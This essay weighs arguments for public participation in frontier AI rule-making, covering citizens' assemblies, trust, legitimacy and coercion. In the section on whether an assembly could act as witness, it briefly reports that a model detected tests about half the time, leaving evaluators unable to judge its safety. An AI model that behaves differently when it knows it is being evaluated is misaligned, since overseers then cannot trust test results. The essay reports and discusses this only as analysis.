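# Why the public should have a part in making frontier AI rules: trust, legitimacy and the objections

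## The question and the background it needs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, and governments in Europe and the United States have begun to write rules for them. Public participation means any organised way, other than voting in elections, for people who are not officials, experts or lobbyists to influence such rules. Some scholars and campaigners want much more public participation in governing frontier AI, for different reasons.

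Frontier AI rules have to settle, for example, whether a company must stop training a model if its own tests show, halfway through, that the model can break into well-defended computer networks. That ability is above a danger threshold, a level set in advance beyond which a model counts as hazardous. Engineers can judge how far to believe the tests and what further training would add. But they have no special authority on how large a risk of attacks on hospitals or power grids a company may impose on strangers in return for cheaper software or faster research. Voters elect legislators to weigh such benefits and harms. The usual division of labour, in which experts advise and elected members decide, therefore already seems to cover both parts of the problem, and anyone who wants to involve other people needs to explain why.

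In their September 2026 essay *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, give one reason for public involvement (Landemore 2026). Earlier that month Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for a slower pace of improvement, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Both promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Landemore and Tang think this is not enough. Each company fears that its rivals will race on, and the governments in Washington and Beijing fear the same of each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters eat best if they all pursue a stag, but each will settle for a hare if he doubts the others. Cooperation requires a way to check what others are doing and a witness every side believes. Evaluators whom the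 companies engage, and who use the companies' own risk thresholds, cannot reassure a rival government. Landemore and Tang put their hopes in a citizens' assembly that would represent all of humanity and answer neither to the companies nor to national governments. A campaign with a related aim, Citizens' Track on AI, seeks to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation central to international AI governance.

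### Who makes the rules at the end of 2026

Legislatures and regulators make binding rules for frontier AI, and developers make private ones for their own models.

The AI Act is the main binding law on AI in the European Union. Since August 2025 it has required providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The enforcement made public so far consists mostly of requests for information. The Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers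 from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had and what they changed afterwards (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Uuk also summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

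As of 2 December, the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law, and the states were moving ahead without one (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier-AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

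Congress may still supersede state AI laws. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As introduced in July, it would bar states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, released an outline that would let stricter state laws survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes.

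Developers also write their own documents, in which they name the dangers they test for, set thresholds and commit to some response when a model passes one. They can generally revise these documents without anyone's permission. For the company in the example, American state law mainly governs what it must disclose, and the Commission's strongest powers concern whether it may sell the model in Europe. The company still largely decides where the threshold lies and whether passing it means a halt.

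### The forms that participation takes

Outsiders already have some access to these rule-makers. In November, members of the AI Act's Advisory Forum elected one co-chair from a digital-rights organisation and another from a Portuguese AI company. Both speak for organised interests, while public participation is for everyone else. The table sets out its four main forms. Its figures are averages from *Models of representative deliberative processes*, which Ieva Česnulaitytė wrote for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies, using 289 cases up to 2020.

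| Form | Who takes part | What they do | What happens to the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public consultation | Anyone who chooses to answer an open call | Comment on a draft or answer set questions, usually alone | Officials read the comments and decide what to use |
| Citizens' assembly | About 90 residents, chosen by lottery | Hear evidence and deliberate for some 19 days spread over 11 months, then vote on recommendations | The authority receives a detailed report, often with a minority report, and responds to it |
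| Citizens' jury | About 34 residents, chosen by lottery | Go through the same stages in about four days | The authority receives a shorter set of joint recommendations |
| Deliberative poll | About 226 residents, chosen by lottery | Answer a survey, discuss the issue for a day or two, answer the survey again | Organisers publish the opinions and how they changed; the group recommends nothing jointly |

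Consultation is the form of public participation that AI rule-makers routinely use. The European Commission is taking comments until 8 January 2027 on draft guidelines for its new ban on "nudification" apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). In July the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes a reply from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a professional advocacy group whose director is a litigator. Comment periods favour established organisations because a submission takes time and resources that most people lack, according to the OECD's *Planning, implementing, and evaluating a citizen participation process*. The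 individuals who answer open calls also tend to be older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. A consultation can turn up a good objection that officials had missed, but it is poor evidence of what the public thinks.

Assemblies, juries and deliberative polls, known collectively as mini-publics, try to avoid this problem through sortition, which means selection by lottery, usually adjusted so that the group resembles the population. In the version the OECD recommends, the authority first invites between 2,000 and 30,000 people at random. From those who accept, organisers hold a second lottery to form a group that matches the population by age, gender, location and similar traits. The invitations reach people who would never answer an open call, but anyone can decline, so willing people remain over-represented. The second lottery corrects for this only on the traits that organisers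 count. The method is also slow and expensive, and it includes few people.

The label "citizens' assembly" is unreliable. Česnulaitytė put five processes that called themselves citizens' assemblies, three British and two Canadian, in the jury category because of how they worked. By her count, only six full assemblies had taken place, compared with 115 juries and panels. A proposal for a "citizens' assembly on AI" may therefore mean a year's work or a couple of weekends, so it is worth asking which is intended.

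The last column of the table leaves out the most variation. Ireland's assembly of 2016 to 2018 considered the constitutional amendment on abortion, among other issues, and the government called a referendum because of its recommendations. In November 2026 about 150 randomly selected EU citizens finished three months of work on democratic resilience, including AI, and made 23 recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that the Commission said these would inform its work. That statement commits the Commission to very little. The OECD advises authorities to involve citizens only while a decision is still open and senior leaders are ready to take the answers into account.

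### Trust and legitimacy

Arguments for participation use two words, trust and legitimacy, that each cover two different things. Trust is people's willingness to rely on an institution, whether or not the institution deserves it. Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that make trust deserved. A well-liked regulator that passes every new model after reading the developer's own summary has people's trust but does not deserve it. A second regulator that reruns the tests and publishes the results is trustworthy, but few people will trust it if a scandal over contaminated blood has turned the country against safety agencies in general. A well-publicised citizens' assembly might improve the reputation of either regulator, but improving the first one's would make matters worse, because more people would rely on it when they should not.

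Normative legitimacy is the moral right to make and enforce rules. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an institution has that right, and surveys can measure the belief but not the right. If a fair election is enough to confer the right, a government that wins one has normative legitimacy, but it lacks much of the perceived kind if millions of citizens are convinced of fraud. A popular strongman who has cancelled elections and closed the newspapers has perceived legitimacy without the normative kind. Philosophers disagree about what confers the right to rule, so the claim that participation makes AI rules legitimate needs an argument and cannot rest on a poll.

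Trust is also different from legitimacy. Someone can accept that the Commission has the right to fine AI companies and still doubt that it employs enough people who understand model evaluations.

### Badano's four justifications

The political philosopher Gabriele Badano (2012), in *Genomics and Public Involvement*, asked why the public should have a part in governing genomics, the study of whole genomes and the uses that people make of it. Participation can be expensive and there are other ways to steer research, so he wanted to know whether it is worth having. He was also dissatisfied with writers who pile up reasons for it without telling them apart, since someone who wants participation for one reason may design it quite differently from someone who wants it for another. He distinguishes four:

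1. **Stability of institutions.** Participation builds public trust in research and in the institutions that use its results, and this makes those institutions more stable.
2. **Civic virtues.** People who discuss public questions become better informed, more independent in judgement and more active in politics.
3. **Better decisions.** Many people together come closer to the correct answer than a few officials and experts do. This is the epistemic argument.
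4. **Legitimacy of coercion.** Political power is coercive power, the power to impose rules on people who have no real choice but to live under them. To exercise it over equals, the state must let them share in making the rules.

Badano accepts only the fourth. He holds that stability has value only in institutions that merit it, that some citizens reasonably reject the ideal of the active and critical citizen, and that laypeople know too little of the science to improve decisions about it. He does not deny that participation raises trust, but he argues that a rise in trust would not be enough to justify it. He defends normative legitimacy, so no survey could refute him directly. His nine-page paper presents an argument with no data of its own, and he describes it as an outline that others should develop.

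Landemore and Tang's argument fits Badano's list awkwardly. It depends on trust between rival companies and governments, whereas he was thinking of the public's trust in its own institutions.

Genomics is a useful comparison because it shares three features with frontier AI. First, it is technical. Few people outside the field can judge the scientific prospects of competing lines of genomic research well enough to divide money among them, just as few outsiders can interpret an AI model's test results. Second, it is morally divisive. Altering the human genome or using people's genetic information touches deep moral and religious beliefs. Disputes over AI are more often about risk and power, but they are hardly milder. Third, the state regulates it, so those who lose the argument have to live with the outcome until someone overturns it. The public has also been involved in genomics for longer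 than in AI, so there are more cases to examine.

The comparison has limits. Private companies make many of the rules for frontier AI, and a company's threshold for its own model does not carry the force of the state, so an argument based on coercion may not apply to it. AI also changes faster. Keith reports that at a panel in Washington on 1 December, the Utah state legislator Doug Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" when he objected to a federal proposal that would override state AI rules for that long. He argued that new risks could appear while the states were unable to act.

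## The case from trust in institutions

The first of Badano's four justifications is that participation builds public trust, which makes institutions more stable. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Kris Rose (2026) argues that Americans are anxious about AI and have also lost faith in the federal government and the technology executives who would have to manage it. He reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to pursue AI regulation, but they disagree about who should write it. Rose, who works at IBM and used to work at Meta, wants governments and companies to turn to the public for guidance. He expects this to ease anxiety about AI, increase its adoption and restore confidence in the institutions.

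A related argument uses the idea of a social licence, the acceptance a company needs from the people its work affects, in addition to any permits the law requires. People can withdraw it by protesting, taking their business elsewhere or voting for politicians who promise a ban. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026), who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks frontier developers' licence is already under strain because opposition to data centres is growing and many people doubt that they will share in the gains. He focuses mainly on the documents, often called constitutions, in which a small number of private actors set out the values a developer's models should follow. He expects the threat of a mass movement against AI to grow as long as people whom the public sees as out of touch remain in charge, and he would let randomly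 selected citizens choose among constitutions.

The idea of social licence extends the trust argument to rules made by private developers, because this version of the argument does not depend on showing that a developer coerces anyone. A developer needs land, electricity, customers and political goodwill, and a hostile public can make all of these harder to get.

### How participation might build trust

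Badano attributes the general claim about stability to Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson and to Jürgen Habermas, all theorists of deliberative democracy. He then describes how this would work in genomics, and his account applies fairly easily to frontier AI.

Open discussion might help more people understand the rules. One example is the rule that a company must halt training when its model proves able to break into well-defended networks. Many people who hear of this rule will not know why the company cannot finish the model and test it afterwards, or what a halt of several weeks would cost. If the discussion is detailed and anyone can follow it, some disagreements that rest on misunderstanding will go away. Badano expects a broader consensus to emerge in this way.

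The discussion has to reach the public, though, and an assembly that meets behind closed doors educates only its members, about ninety people. Giving people information is not enough either. The handbook chapter *Mobilising Public Expertise in Health Research Regulation* (2021) draws on research into the public understanding of science to argue that more detail and better technical protections are unlikely to raise trust by themselves. It gives the example of care.data, an English scheme for using patients' records that was lawful but failed to gain public support. Explaining again how officials have balanced privacy against research will not persuade people who object to that balance.

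Fair procedure is meant to deal with the disagreement that remains. Suppose the owner of a small software firm opposes the mandatory halt and loses. If officials wrote the rule after private meetings with the largest developers, she will suspect that her bigger competitors got what they wanted. If both sides argued their case in public, before ordinary people with nothing to gain, she has less reason for suspicion and may put up with the result. Rose hopes that people will even embrace the trade-offs in a technology because they helped shape its design.

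Almost nobody in a large country will have taken part, however. Badano's wording is more careful: he says the public trusts institutions that involve "their representatives". The millions who did not take part will therefore trust an institution only if they regard the few who did as representing them. Frazier thinks Congress cannot win that trust, because a significant share of Americans would reflexively challenge any decision it made. He is also unimpressed by Meta's attempts. A user vote on some of its policies failed for lack of turnout, and its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about what users may post, consists of elite lawyers, former policymakers and civil-society figures with no direct connection to the users.

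Rose takes the opposite view of the Oversight Board. He thinks it proves that an independent body led by experts can settle questions that companies struggle to settle themselves. He also cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than government or industry to handle AI guardrails. That finding is a problem for his own case, because if people already trust independent experts, an expert regulator kept separate from politics might win as much acceptance as an assembly would. Someone who wants participation only to build trust should then choose the regulator.

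Participation can also give early warning of what people will not tolerate. Badano has in mind research and applications so sensitive that scientists should stay away from them. Opinion polls do this badly because, as Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*, they provide only broad indicators of how the public might judge a proposal. People who have spent several days on a question can attach conditions to their answers. They might welcome a model that finds security flaws in hospital software but refuse to let it be sold to the general public. Rose thinks that public concerns could also help policymakers decide which problems to take up first.

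Early warning works by changing what an institution does, whereas the other two mechanisms, understanding and fair procedure, could raise trust in a rule even if officials never changed their first draft. Rose believes that participation does raise trust in practice, and points to Taiwan, but even if he is right, there is still the question of what that effect would justify.

### Trust between rivals

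Landemore and Tang want to create trust between parties that are racing each other. They see the race between developers as part of the race between the United States and China, because American developers and officials argue that binding rules at home would let China win. If the two governments could agree on a pace, the developers would lose that excuse.

The table shows the choice facing two developers, A and B. Pacing means training slowly enough for safety work to keep up. The numbers are illustrative, but their order follows Landemore and Tang's description, in which a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead and the worst result is holding back while a rival races.

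| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does best to match B, since pacing earns it 4 rather than 3 if B paces, and racing earns it 2 rather than 0 if B races. A's choice therefore depends on p, the probability it assigns to B pacing. Pacing earns A an average of 4p, and racing earns it 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better only when 4p is greater than 2 + p, which means p is above two-thirds.

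At even odds, A races because racing has an expected payoff of 2.5 and pacing only 2, even though it would prefer that both of them pace. If a witness A believes raises p to 0.9, A paces, because pacing now has an expected payoff of 3.6 and racing 2.9. Nobody has threatened A or changed what it wants, which is why Landemore and Tang say that the way out of a stag hunt is assurance and not coercion.

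With more rivals, each one has to be more reliable. In the hunting parable, a single deserter loses everyone the stag. Suppose A has five rivals and thinks each is 90% likely to pace, independently of the rest. The chance that all five pace is about 59%, which is below two-thirds, so A races.

Private reassurance is not enough either. If A learns in confidence that B has slowed down, B does not know that A has learned it and may speed up again out of fear of what A will do. Each side needs to know that the other knows. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier developers. He thought it would help establish "common knowledge" that developers may need ways to coordinate. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools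 for pacing, which the signatories say do not yet exist.

The argument depends on one number in the table, the 3 that A earns by racing while B paces. Suppose A values that lead at 5 because it expects whoever is ahead next year to control the technology for good. Racing then earns 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from pacing for every possible p. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so even a perfect witness would not slow A down.

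Landemore and Tang deny that the AI race is like this, since a lead that might ruin everyone would ruin the leader too. Their argument will convince someone who takes the danger seriously, but an official who thinks the danger exaggerated will value the lead more. Companies' behaviour does not settle the matter. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) recounts that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A company that would hold back if it trusted its rivals to do the same would want such a clause, but so would a company that meant to race anyway and needed an excuse.

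Tang seems to doubt that assurance is enough by itself. Eight days before the joint essay appeared, Tang wrote in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026) that breaking the deadlock takes shared rules, and offered the Montreal Protocol as a model. Investors made managers switch to ozone-safe refrigerants only after the treaty set a date for phasing out the old ones. A treaty deadline reassures each company that its competitors must switch too, but it also makes holding out expensive, so the example supports combining assurance with coercion.

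### Whether an assembly could be the witness

The verification that Landemore and Tang call for is technical work. It requires finding out whether a developer is running a large undeclared training job, which residents chosen by lottery cannot discover by deliberating. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that citizens can grasp the basics of technical incidents but that assemblies are not well suited to diagnosing them.

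Inspectors also struggle to assess frontier models. When outside testers examined OpenAI's Astra model, it detected about half the time that it was being tested, according to 80,000 Hours, and the testers told the company that they could not say whether it was safe. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred "pacing" to "pause" as a goal. An assembly would face the same problems because it would depend on the inspectors' findings.

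The assembly is better suited to be the witness that all sides can believe. Landemore and Tang rule out evaluators chosen by the companies for that role. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos also asks how evaluators would be selected, and she objects to letting firms that profit from AI decide how much risk society should accept. An assembly could appoint the inspectors and set the thresholds itself. Few of its members would have a stake in a developer or a ministry career to protect, and nobody could win them over in advance, because nobody would know who they would be.

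A rival government would still want to know who runs the lottery, who picks the experts who brief the members, and whether members who live under an authoritarian government can speak freely. An official in Beijing has no obvious reason to believe an assembly just because the Americans in it are ordinary people. An inspectorate staffed jointly by the two governments would be equally independent of the companies, and each side would have its own people on it. But the two governments might quietly overlook each other's breaches, so third countries would have more reason to believe an assembly that answered to neither.

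A few weeks before the joint essay, Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* had proposed a worldwide consultation leading to a global assembly. No court could enforce the resulting document. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, it would work by damaging the reputation of states that flout it, and Landemore accepts that many signatories violate the declaration daily. Over decades, such a norm may change what people expect of their governments, but a developer cannot use it to find out whether another started a training run last week. Landemore also expects holdouts to lose access to joint safety research and preferential supplies of chips. These penalties might well work, but they would do so by making racing less rewarding, and assurance is supposed to make penalties unnecessary.

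Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hope an assembly could slow the race by activating and educating millions of people, rather than by acting as a witness. If that succeeded, governments that raced might have to answer to voters who wanted them to stop, which would again change the payoffs.

An assembly looks better suited to reassuring citizens than rival states. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* gives the example of an assembly helping to set limits in advance on what officials may do in an AI emergency. Officials could then act fast, and citizens would know that officials' powers were limited. In a race between states, inspectors would still have to do the verifying, and an assembly could at most lend authority to the thresholds they apply.

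### Badano's objection

Badano asks why anyone should want a particular institution to be stable, and follows John Rawls in treating justice as the first virtue of institutions, ahead of efficiency and stability. Running smoothly does not by itself make an institution worth keeping. A well-liked regulator that approves every new model after reading the developer's own summary may run smoothly for ten years without anyone in parliament proposing to replace it, but its stability would only prolong weak oversight.

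Badano agrees that institutions must be sufficiently stable, but he calls the relevance of trust secondary. In his view, participation must first be justified on other grounds, and any gain in trust is then welcome.

He adds that if the purpose is to prevent the distrust people feel when nobody has asked them, well-publicised events near the end of the process may be enough, when the general questions are closed and only concrete applications remain. Late involvement can even identify the applications that would provoke the most hostile reactions. A developer could follow this advice fully by setting its own danger thresholds in private, training the model, and then inviting a thousand people to discuss how a chatbot should talk about politics. Participants might enjoy the event and trust the company more, but the thresholds would not change.

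At that point participation has turned into persuasion. Writers on both sides of the debate see this danger. *Mobilising Public Expertise in Health Research Regulation* warns that much engagement with patients and the public may be superficial and even manipulative. Frazier calls token public engagement "participation washing". One way to tell participation from persuasion is to ask what the organisers would do if the participants understood everything and trusted the institution less as a result. An organiser who wants trust has to count that as a failure, even though the participants may have learned something true.

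Rose's proposal is open to this worry because he lists wider adoption of AI among the benefits. He also wants public concern to shape the technology, so the proposal is more than public relations. But he would have the public set values and priorities, while experts handle implementation and matters "beyond public view", such as national security, without constantly having to deal with political controversies. A threshold for a model that can break into power grids is very likely a matter of national security, so the public might have no say in the decisions that could harm it most, even if it had a say in nearly all the others.

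### Deserved trust and workable rules

A defender can reply that participation should aim at deserved trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill advises institutions to earn trust by demonstrating trustworthiness, and *Mobilising Public Expertise in Health Research Regulation* applies her advice to public deliberation. On that view, deliberation makes governance more trustworthy because it brings out interests that officials, experts and organised groups tend to miss, and forces someone to weigh them against each other. A regulator that relies on developers' own summaries would not be trustworthy in this sense, so Badano's objection no longer applies.

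The defender still has to explain why participation makes an institution more deserving of trust. Members of an assembly might notice that small rural hospitals cannot patch their software as fast as the draft rule assumes, and the rule might improve as a result. The benefit is then a better decision, so the argument from trust has become the epistemic argument. Even if the rule stays the same, the regulator might deserve more trust because it had to justify itself to the people who bear the risk. But this is an argument about legitimacy, because it concerns what rulers owe to those they rule.

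A small part of the reply is still about trust. A dishonest regulator would avoid the risk of opening its files to ninety strangers, so a regulator that is willing to do so gives some evidence of its honesty. Publishing the files would give similar evidence and cost less.

The other reply is that rules need trust to work at all. A halt rule depends on engineers reporting what they see, developers not moving their training abroad, and the next legislature not repealing it. Colorado has already repealed and replaced its landmark AI law. If distrust makes a halt rule fail, the rule won't protect hospitals, even if its threshold was sensible.

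This reply depends less on legitimacy, because the value of trust comes from the attacks that the rule prevents. It supports participation only if participation keeps the rule in force better than a good safety record or a panel of respected experts would, which is an empirical question. It also assumes that the rule is a good one, which is what people disagree about. The owner of the software firm thinks that the halt costs more than it saves. Telling her that participation will make other people put up with it gives her no reason to obey. To give her one, a defender has to explain what entitles an assembly or a legislature to bind her, which is a question of legitimacy.

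Landemore and Tang's argument belongs with this second reply, with developers and states in place of citizens. Trust between rivals is valuable because it would let them slow down, which matters because of the danger. But rivals who trust each other can still strike a bad bargain. Developers who agree on a pace might use the agreement to hold back smaller competitors, and Ramos asks whether American antitrust law would stand in the way. The American and Chinese governments might settle on a threshold that suits them both but leaves people in Lagos or Jakarta with a risk they never agreed to run. An assembly of all humanity would give those people a voice. They should have one because they have a claim to share in setting the threshold, even if the two governments trust each other completely.

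## The case from the legitimacy of coercive power

The owner of the small software firm still lacks a reason to obey a halt rule that she thinks is mistaken. Telling her that the rule is right will not help, because she disagrees. The last of Badano's justifications, and the only one he accepts, would give her a different kind of reason, which is that the rule is partly her own because she had a share in making it.

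### The argument in steps

Badano states the argument in under two pages. Written out in full, it runs as follows:

1. Political power is coercive, and people have no real choice but to live under it.
2. Every citizen holds an equal share of political authority.
3. A state can coerce such citizens and still respect them as equals only if its binding decisions come from a process that makes obedience a form of self-rule.
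4. That process must be deliberative, meaning that it aims at decisions acceptable to every citizen.
5. Citizens must also take part in it.
6. Decisions about genomics bind citizens and deeply affect their interests.
7. The governance of genomics must therefore be both deliberative and participatory.

The idea of equal shares comes from Rawls, who held that political power is ultimately the power of the public as a collective body. On this view, an official who shuts down a business uses power that belongs partly to the business's owner. To explain how the owner can share in this power and also be subject to it, Badano cites Jean-Jacques Rousseau's claim that "obedience to a law one prescribes to oneself is liberty". If citizens make the law, a state that enforces it is holding them to their own decision. Badano cites a single article for the requirement that citizens take part, published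 in 1997 by the political theorists Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel. He adds that several writers on rationing medical care also want to combine deliberation with public involvement.

The argument does not assume that laypeople understand model evaluations as well as engineers do, or that participation makes anyone more trusting or virtuous. The owner is entitled to her share even if she uses it badly, just as a careless voter is entitled to vote. Badano goes further, holding that a decision is valuable only if a legitimate process produced it. That is too strong for safety rules, because a halt that keeps a hospital's computers running is worth something to the patients whoever ordered it. He needs only the weaker claim that officials can wrong people by imposing even a good rule on them.

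### Acceptable to all, or made by all

The weakest step in the argument is the move from decisions that every citizen can accept to decisions that citizens help to make. Suppose a panel of officials spends a year working through every objection to the halt rule and drafts a version that even the software firm's owner could accept. Every citizen could accept this rule, although none helped to make it. Now suppose that every adult votes, and a majority exempts the country's largest employer from the rule. Patients in the hospitals at risk have good reason to reject that result, even though everyone took part. A process can have either feature without the other, so anyone who wants both has to argue for each.

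Officials may be unable to know what citizens would accept unless they ask, but this reply makes participation a way of gathering information, and interviews might gather it just as well. The reply is also a version of the epistemic argument, which Badano rejects and considers inconsistent with his own argument.

A better repair starts from the fact that the test of acceptability can allow more than one answer. A halt rule has to specify how often a model must succeed in breaking into a test network before training stops. One success in ten attempts might be a defensible threshold, and so might one in four. Most people could accept either, but the choice shifts burdens from some of them to others. Badano himself thinks that on questions this specific, ethical principles can only narrow the options to a range of "correct-enough" answers, and that a decision-making process has to choose one.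 Whoever chooses cannot tell the people who lose out that no other answer was acceptable. If citizens hold authority in equal shares, a few officials have no obvious right to keep that choice to themselves.

This argument gives citizens a claim to some share in the choice, but it does not specify the form of that share, and electing the legislators who choose might be enough. If freedom means obeying a law one has prescribed to oneself, a law written by a citizens' assembly of ninety strangers does not make the millions outside it free. They had an equal chance of being selected, but that is not an equal share of power. Rousseau's formula, read strictly, requires a vote by everyone, though ordinary elections might satisfy a looser reading. An assembly falls somewhere between the two readings, and Badano does not choose between them.

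### Who is coerced

In genomics, Badano can appeal to public funding as well as regulation, because citizens pay for much of the research whether or not they approve of it. Companies pay for most frontier AI development, so the argument for public involvement in AI has to rest mainly on the rules and how they affect different people.

The clearest case of coercion is the fine a developer faces for breaking the EU's AI Act. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The company could avoid this threat by leaving the European market, which is easier for it than for a local baker who objects to hygiene rules, but giving up a market of about 450 million people is a poor alternative.

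The rest of the argument applies poorly to the developer, though, because equal shares of authority belong to citizens and a company is not a citizen. Most of the engineers and managers at an American developer have no share in European political authority, and those who are EU citizens have the same claim as any other citizen. If the coercion of developers were the reason for participation, developers would have the best claim to more of it, even though they need it least because they already employ lawyers and lobbyists.

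A better example is a translator in Lyon whose work depends on a model that the Commission removes from the market. The Commission threatens only the provider, which then cuts her off, but public power has still closed an option to her, as it does when a medicines regulator keeps a drug from a patient. She is a citizen too, so the argument applies to her in full. How much she loses depends on what else she can use. If three similar models remain on sale, she loses an afternoon switching to one of them, but if the rule covers every model above a certain level of capability, she has to do without that capability.

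The nurse's case is harder to classify as coercion. Her hospital loses its records because a developer kept training a model that could break into well-defended networks, and no law required the developer to stop. Coercion ordinarily means using force or threats to make people do something or to prevent them from doing it. Nobody has done that to the nurse. She faced a risk and then suffered harm, but a man who lives below a badly built dam also faces a risk without being coerced.

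The state coerces the nurse here only in a very broad sense of the word. If she and her colleagues walked into the data centre to switch off the machines, the police would remove them, so the state does in a way force her to put up with the danger. But the police would also remove her from a neighbour's garden if she went in to repaint a fence she disliked. If every lawful activity involves coercing the people who dislike it, the word no longer distinguishes one case from another. Someone could reserve it for grave risks that people cannot avoid, but then the argument rests on the gravity of the risk, and calling it coercion adds little.

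It matters whether somebody decided that there should be no rule. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act in the US Congress would have barred states from adding their own duties on outside audits. If a nurse's state wanted to require such audits, a binding act of Congress would deprive her of that protection and of a power she shared with the state's other citizens. Her complaint fits Badano's argument much better than the complaint of a nurse in a country where no legislator has yet considered the question.

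For bystanders in general, domination is a more useful idea than coercion. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) takes from the philosopher Philip Pettit the principle that nobody should have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. A developer that sets its own danger threshold, and can raise it next month without asking anyone, has that capacity over the nurse even when nothing goes wrong. Rost asks whether the people affected can challenge, review and override the decisions made about them. Rost rated six ways of governing AI, from sentencing software to developers' voluntary commitments, and found legitimacy and non-domination under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system. These are one analyst's ratings, offered as hypotheses. They also don't settle who should exercise the control, and a strict regulator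 answerable to the courts might protect the nurse without any assembly.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

Many of the rules that users encounter are private. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that developers already exercise something like public authority through the constitutions and safeguards they build into their models. In his view, better procedure cannot make up for the lack of public authorship. Meta's Oversight Board may make the company's decisions about users' posts less arbitrary, but it cannot justify Meta's having that power. But Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy. If all users came to believe that a developer had the right to rule them, his problem would disappear and Badano's would remain. A conclusion about the right itself requires showing that private rules coerce people, or finding another reason why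 they need justifying.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, take up the coercion route. They compare two ways of choosing the values that constrain an AI system: leaving the choice to moral experts, or giving it to the people the system affects. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and philosophers disagree about whether there are right answers at all, so a developer cannot justify its constraints by proving them correct. Democratic choice is supposed to provide a political justification instead. For the coercion argument to favour democratic choice over experts, its supporters have to show four things:

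1. The constraints on an AI system can coerce people.
2. That coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic process can supply the missing justification.
4. Experts cannot prevent the illegitimate coercion by other means.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four, but the difficulties are not equally serious.

Steingrüber and Baum consider whether an AI's constraints can coerce its users, using the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If this is coercion, the coercer is whoever set the constraint, and the assistant is only the means. Coercion can be indirect, as when an abusive partner controls someone's bank account. But the assistant's user can go to the shop herself or switch to another assistant. As long as that is easy, Steingrüber and Baum see no more coercion than at a supermarket that stocks only vegan food. The refusal becomes coercive when the assistant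 is the standard way to shop, in law or in practice. An ordinary chatbot refusal rarely coerces anyone by this test, because other chatbots are available. It would be different if a benefits office accepted claims only through one model, and it might be different if every leading developer had adopted the same refusal.

The test was made for users and does not help the nurse. She has no exit, because switching to another chatbot would not protect her hospital's network, but nobody is restricting what she may do either. The coercion argument for private rules therefore does not cover her, although she has the most at stake.

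The claim that the coercion would be unjustified is easier to defend, because forcing people to do things normally requires a good reason. Steingrüber and Baum point out that someone who appeals to deep moral uncertainty cannot also be completely certain that coercion is wrong. This tension is mild because, as they suggest, people can be surer of some moral claims than of others. For example, many people who disagree about eating meat would agree that imposing a diet on someone needs justification.

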